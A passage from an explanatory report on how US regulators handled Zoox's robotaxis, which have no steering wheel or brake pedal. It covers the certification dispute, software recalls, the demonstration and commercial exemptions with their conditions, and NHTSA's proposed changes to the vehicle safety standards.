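Zoox fixed this fault in nine days, while the dispute over the brake pedal had been going on for years. The crash was also a more direct sign of danger than most of the inspectors' findings, and measuring a parked vehicle would not have revealed its cause.

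Other faults appeared as the robotaxis drove more. In San Francisco on 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi and fell beside it. The vehicle then began to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to software that could lose track of a person lying right next to the vehicle.

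In June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. It then backed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis the following month. A week earlier, the top US auto safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

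## Why did the investigation end in an exemption, and what followed?

On 5 June 2025, about six months after receiving the inspection report, Zoox asked NHTSA for a demonstration exemption. It did not concede that its certificate was wrong, and maintained that it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. Zoox said that it was applying "in order to resolve this matter" after recent conversations with the agency, and that it expected an exemption to settle the investigation.

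Zoox acknowledged that NHTSA saw an exemption as the only way to resolve the dispute. Zoox also suggested that NHTSA reinterpret the standards, which would have suited the company much better because it would have supported the original certificate and let Zoox charge fares and build as many vehicles as it liked. But reinterpretation would have required NHTSA to reverse its position on the brake pedal, while an exemption let both sides keep their readings of the standards.

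Zoox and NHTSA also had practical reasons to settle. Settling let Zoox avoid a final finding against its whole fleet, and it let NHTSA avoid a possible court fight with a company whose technology the transportation secretary wanted to promote.

Zoox proposed to carry invited riders in Foster City, San Francisco and the Las Vegas area, and eventually in Austin and Miami, for at least 52 weeks. It promised not to take revenue from fares through its app. But it argued in a footnote that the law did not expressly prohibit commercial activity under a demonstration exemption.

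### An import exemption for American vehicles

NHTSA had traditionally used section 30114(a), the basis for demonstration exemptions, only for vehicles built abroad, but Zoox built its robotaxis in the United States. From 2016 through 2024, the agency exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states.

The agency's chief counsel had removed this obstacle in a letter of 24 April 2025, six weeks before Zoox applied. In its letter granting Zoox's request, NHTSA (2025) said that the section does not mention a vehicle's country of origin, so American vehicles qualify too. The agency was still writing permanent procedures for American vehicles, but said it could decide requests one at a time in the meantime because the section did not need regulations to take effect.

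The new reading fits the text of the law well, and the old practice had put American manufacturers at an odd disadvantage. The change also makes NHTSA's complaint that Zoox had certified its vehicles "rather than seeking an available exemption" seem a little unfair. In 2022, the only exemption available in practice to an American robotaxi maker was the slow commercial one that GM had tried, because NHTSA did not open the demonstration route to American vehicles until almost three years after Zoox certified. Zoox could still have applied for a commercial exemption and kept its vehicles off public roads while it waited, possibly for years.

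NHTSA granted Zoox's request on 4 August 2025, after 60 days. NHTSA (2025) announced it as the first demonstration exemption for American-built automated vehicles.

### The terms of the demonstration exemption

The exemption came with 28 conditions and lasted one year. Zoox could not sell the vehicles or charge fares, including through subscriptions. The exemption covered only vehicles on an agreed list, and Zoox had to ask again before adding others.

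NHTSA limited the robotaxis to agreed areas and to roads with speed limits of up to 40 miles an hour in Foster City, 25 in San Francisco and 45 in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The agreed areas did not include Austin or Miami. At first, Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time. To lift that limit, it had to report on a full month of operation, supply further data, meet with NHTSA and reasonably consider the agency's feedback.

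The robotaxis could not drive in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, in winds above 25 miles an hour, or on very wet roads. These limits made the missing wipers and defoggers less important, although NHTSA did not give that as its reason. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over. Staff could drive a vehicle remotely only for short tasks such as recovering or repositioning it.

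Zoox had to tell passengers about the exemption before they boarded and display notices about it inside and outside each vehicle. It also had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with all applicable safety standards. Children under eight could not ride, and older children needed an adult with them.

The reporting conditions were extensive. Zoox had one business day to report a crash or an injury, and five to report lesser incidents, such as a traffic citation or a robotaxi stuck in a lane for more than two minutes. Each month it had to list events such as:

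- unplanned shutdowns of the driving system
- unplanned help from a remote assistant
- lost connections lasting more than 15 seconds
- very hard braking or acceleration

It also had to keep video of these events for at least four months and report how far each vehicle had driven.

If the vehicle had been validly certified, Zoox would have had far fewer obligations to NHTSA. It would still have had to recall the vehicle for safety defects, answer the agency's demands for information, and report certain crashes under a standing order that covers automated vehicles. But it would not have needed federal permission to charge fares, expand its fleet or enter a new city, and it would not have had to report its mileage to the agency every month.

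The exemption gave NHTSA the mileage of Zoox's fleet, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, but did not require Zoox to publish the figure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, has complained that most companies do not report how far their automated vehicles drive, according to PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*.

NHTSA also gained more power to stop the vehicles. It could suspend or revoke Zoox's exemption at its own discretion, for example if it had a safety concern or Zoox broke a condition of the exemption, without having to establish a violation or a defect.

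Outsiders could not check all of this. NHTSA withheld the list of vehicles and the maps of permitted areas, and blacked out some of the limits on remote operation, because Zoox had claimed that this information was confidential.

Some of the exemption's conditions depended on the software they were meant to restrict. The ban on driving in heavy smoke was in force when a robotaxi drove into the smoky fire scene in June 2026. Zoox may not have broken the rule, because the exemption made allowance for situations that a vehicle encountered unexpectedly. But a robotaxi can avoid smoke only if it recognises it. The recall that followed, which NHTSA acknowledged in *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), concerned this ability to recognise smoke.

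### What NHTSA left undecided

NHTSA closed the investigation on the day it granted the exemption. The exemption applied to all 64 vehicles in the case except some from the 2023 model year, which Zoox had taken off public roads. The agency said it closed the case because every purpose-built Zoox vehicle still driving on US public roads now had federal permission.

The exemption allowed Zoox to run the vehicles from August 2025 onward, but did not settle whether its 2022 certificate had been valid. In its closing document, NHTSA recorded no final decision that the vehicles violated a standard, no recall and no penalty. The agency also did not decide whether Zoox had used reasonable care or had broken the law by driving the vehicles on public roads for two and a half years before the exemption.

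NHTSA came closest to ruling on Zoox's certification when it ordered the company to remove its statements of compliance. But the order was a condition of the exemption, and a vehicle that needs an exemption should not carry a label saying that it meets every standard. Zoox could remove the statements without admitting that they had been false.

### The commercial exemption

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after NHTSA allowed it to run a free service. It asked to be excused from parts of eight standards for two years, arguing that complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

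To use that ground, Zoox had to argue almost the opposite of what it had certified in 2022. According to the Federal Register notice, the application discussed how the vehicle's design "precludes compliance certification" with parts of the standards. NHTSA gave the missing brake pedal as an example. The quoted phrase is from the agency's summary, not Zoox's own wording. Although a company can seek an exemption without giving up its legal position, the argument is hard to reconcile with Zoox's certification that the same design met every applicable standard.

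NHTSA announced in September 2025 that it had received the application, and then asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations. Zoox answered in January 2026 and supplied an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. NHTSA took public comments from 11 March to 10 April and received 120. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, supported the petition. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, referred in its comment to its wider campaign to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers.

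NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox the exemption, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the legal maximum, and charge for rides if state and local authorities allow it. It cannot sell the vehicles to the public. The decision took about eleven months, compared with nearly sixteen for Nuro's much simpler cargo vehicle. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Zoox's exemption was the first of its kind for a commercial robotaxi.

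NHTSA accepted Zoox's argument about overall safety. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the robotaxi's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately".

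Morrison's two remarks concern different things, since a vehicle's brakes can outperform the standard while its software still misjudges when to use them. Zoox's fleet of 105 vehicles was probably too small to provide much evidence about rare, serious crashes. NHTSA therefore allowed commercial service while it continued to collect evidence about how the vehicles drove.

Although two of the eight standards deal with crash protection, the exemption probably does not let Zoox protect its passengers less well. FMVSS No. 201 covers how a car's interior protects people in a crash, and No. 208 covers crash protection more generally, including airbags. Zoox probably needed relief from requirements for items such as sun visors and warning labels. NHTSA's plans for updating the two standards for automated vehicles concern those items, and Zoox filed an airbag label with its application.

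### Permission that can change

NHTSA controls the service through Operational Authorizations. A manufacturer starts under an initial authorization, which sets the terms on which its vehicles may operate. The manufacturer can later ask for changes, and NHTSA can expand what it allows as the technology matures. When it asked for comments in March, the agency said it might change operating terms through public letters while an exemption is in effect.

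Many of Zoox's conditions resemble those of the demonstration exemption. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists trained remote assistants, limits on driving in bad weather, and monthly and incident reports. Zoox must also disclose major software and hardware releases. NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorization, and Zoox must be able to take every vehicle out of service if the agency identifies an imminent safety risk.

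All remote operators must be in the United States. Zoox must also publish maps of where its vehicles operate, which corrects one of the weaknesses of the earlier exemption.

This arrangement suits software better than a certificate does. Zoox certified its vehicle once, in June 2022, but has changed the driving system repeatedly since. Under an Operational Authorization, NHTSA can respond to those changes without waiting for a new application or a recall. The drawback is that the arrangement relies heavily on the agency's willingness to use its discretion and on whether it has the staff to read the reports.

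NHTSA also wants to use the data to write its first standards on automated driving, according to Baker Donelson. Morrison said he expected the standards by the end of the Trump administration, and the agency has funded a three-year, $5 million consortium to speed up the work.

### Changing the rules instead

Alongside the commercial exemption, NHTSA announced an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before taking public comment. The rule lets the NHTSA administrator extend a commercial exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect, which could include Zoox's existing fleet. Until then, a commercial exemption could cover only vehicles built after it took effect, so Zoox would have had to build new robotaxis before it could charge fares.

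The original demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026, four days after the commercial one began. Zoox then had 15 days to show that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles or would keep them off public roads. Without the new rule, it would have needed further demonstration permission to keep using them, and even then could not have charged fares.

NHTSA is also changing the standards. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes its progress up to 30 July 2026. The status of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption was as follows.

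| Subject | Standard | Status on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windshield defrosting and wiping | Nos. 103 and 104 | Change proposed |
| Brakes | No. 135 | Change proposed |
| Lamps | No. 108 | Change planned |
| Mirrors and rearview display | No. 111 | Change planned |
| Sun visors and warning labels | Nos. 201 and 208 | Change planned |
| Glazing | No. 205 | Not listed |

Proposed changes do not take effect until NHTSA issues a final rule, so a passenger car still needs a brake pedal, wipers and a defroster unless it has an exemption.

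NHTSA said that exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes this work. That would remove the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, which applies only to exempted vehicles. But the list does not include the glazing standard, so unless NHTSA changes that rule too, Zoox may have to fit a different windshield or keep asking for exemptions.

Final rules would also remove the conditions attached to the exemptions. A manufacturer that could certify a robotaxi without a brake pedal would not have to send NHTSA monthly mileage reports or keep a remote assistant on duty, unless the agency required this in some other way. NHTSA has proposed changes to the equipment rules but does not yet have a standard for automated driving, so the conditions could end before such a standard exists.

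Tesla faces some of the same questions with its Cybercab, which also has no human controls. Tesla had started producing the vehicle by late July 2026, but Reuters reported that the company had not explained how it would obtain regulatory approval.
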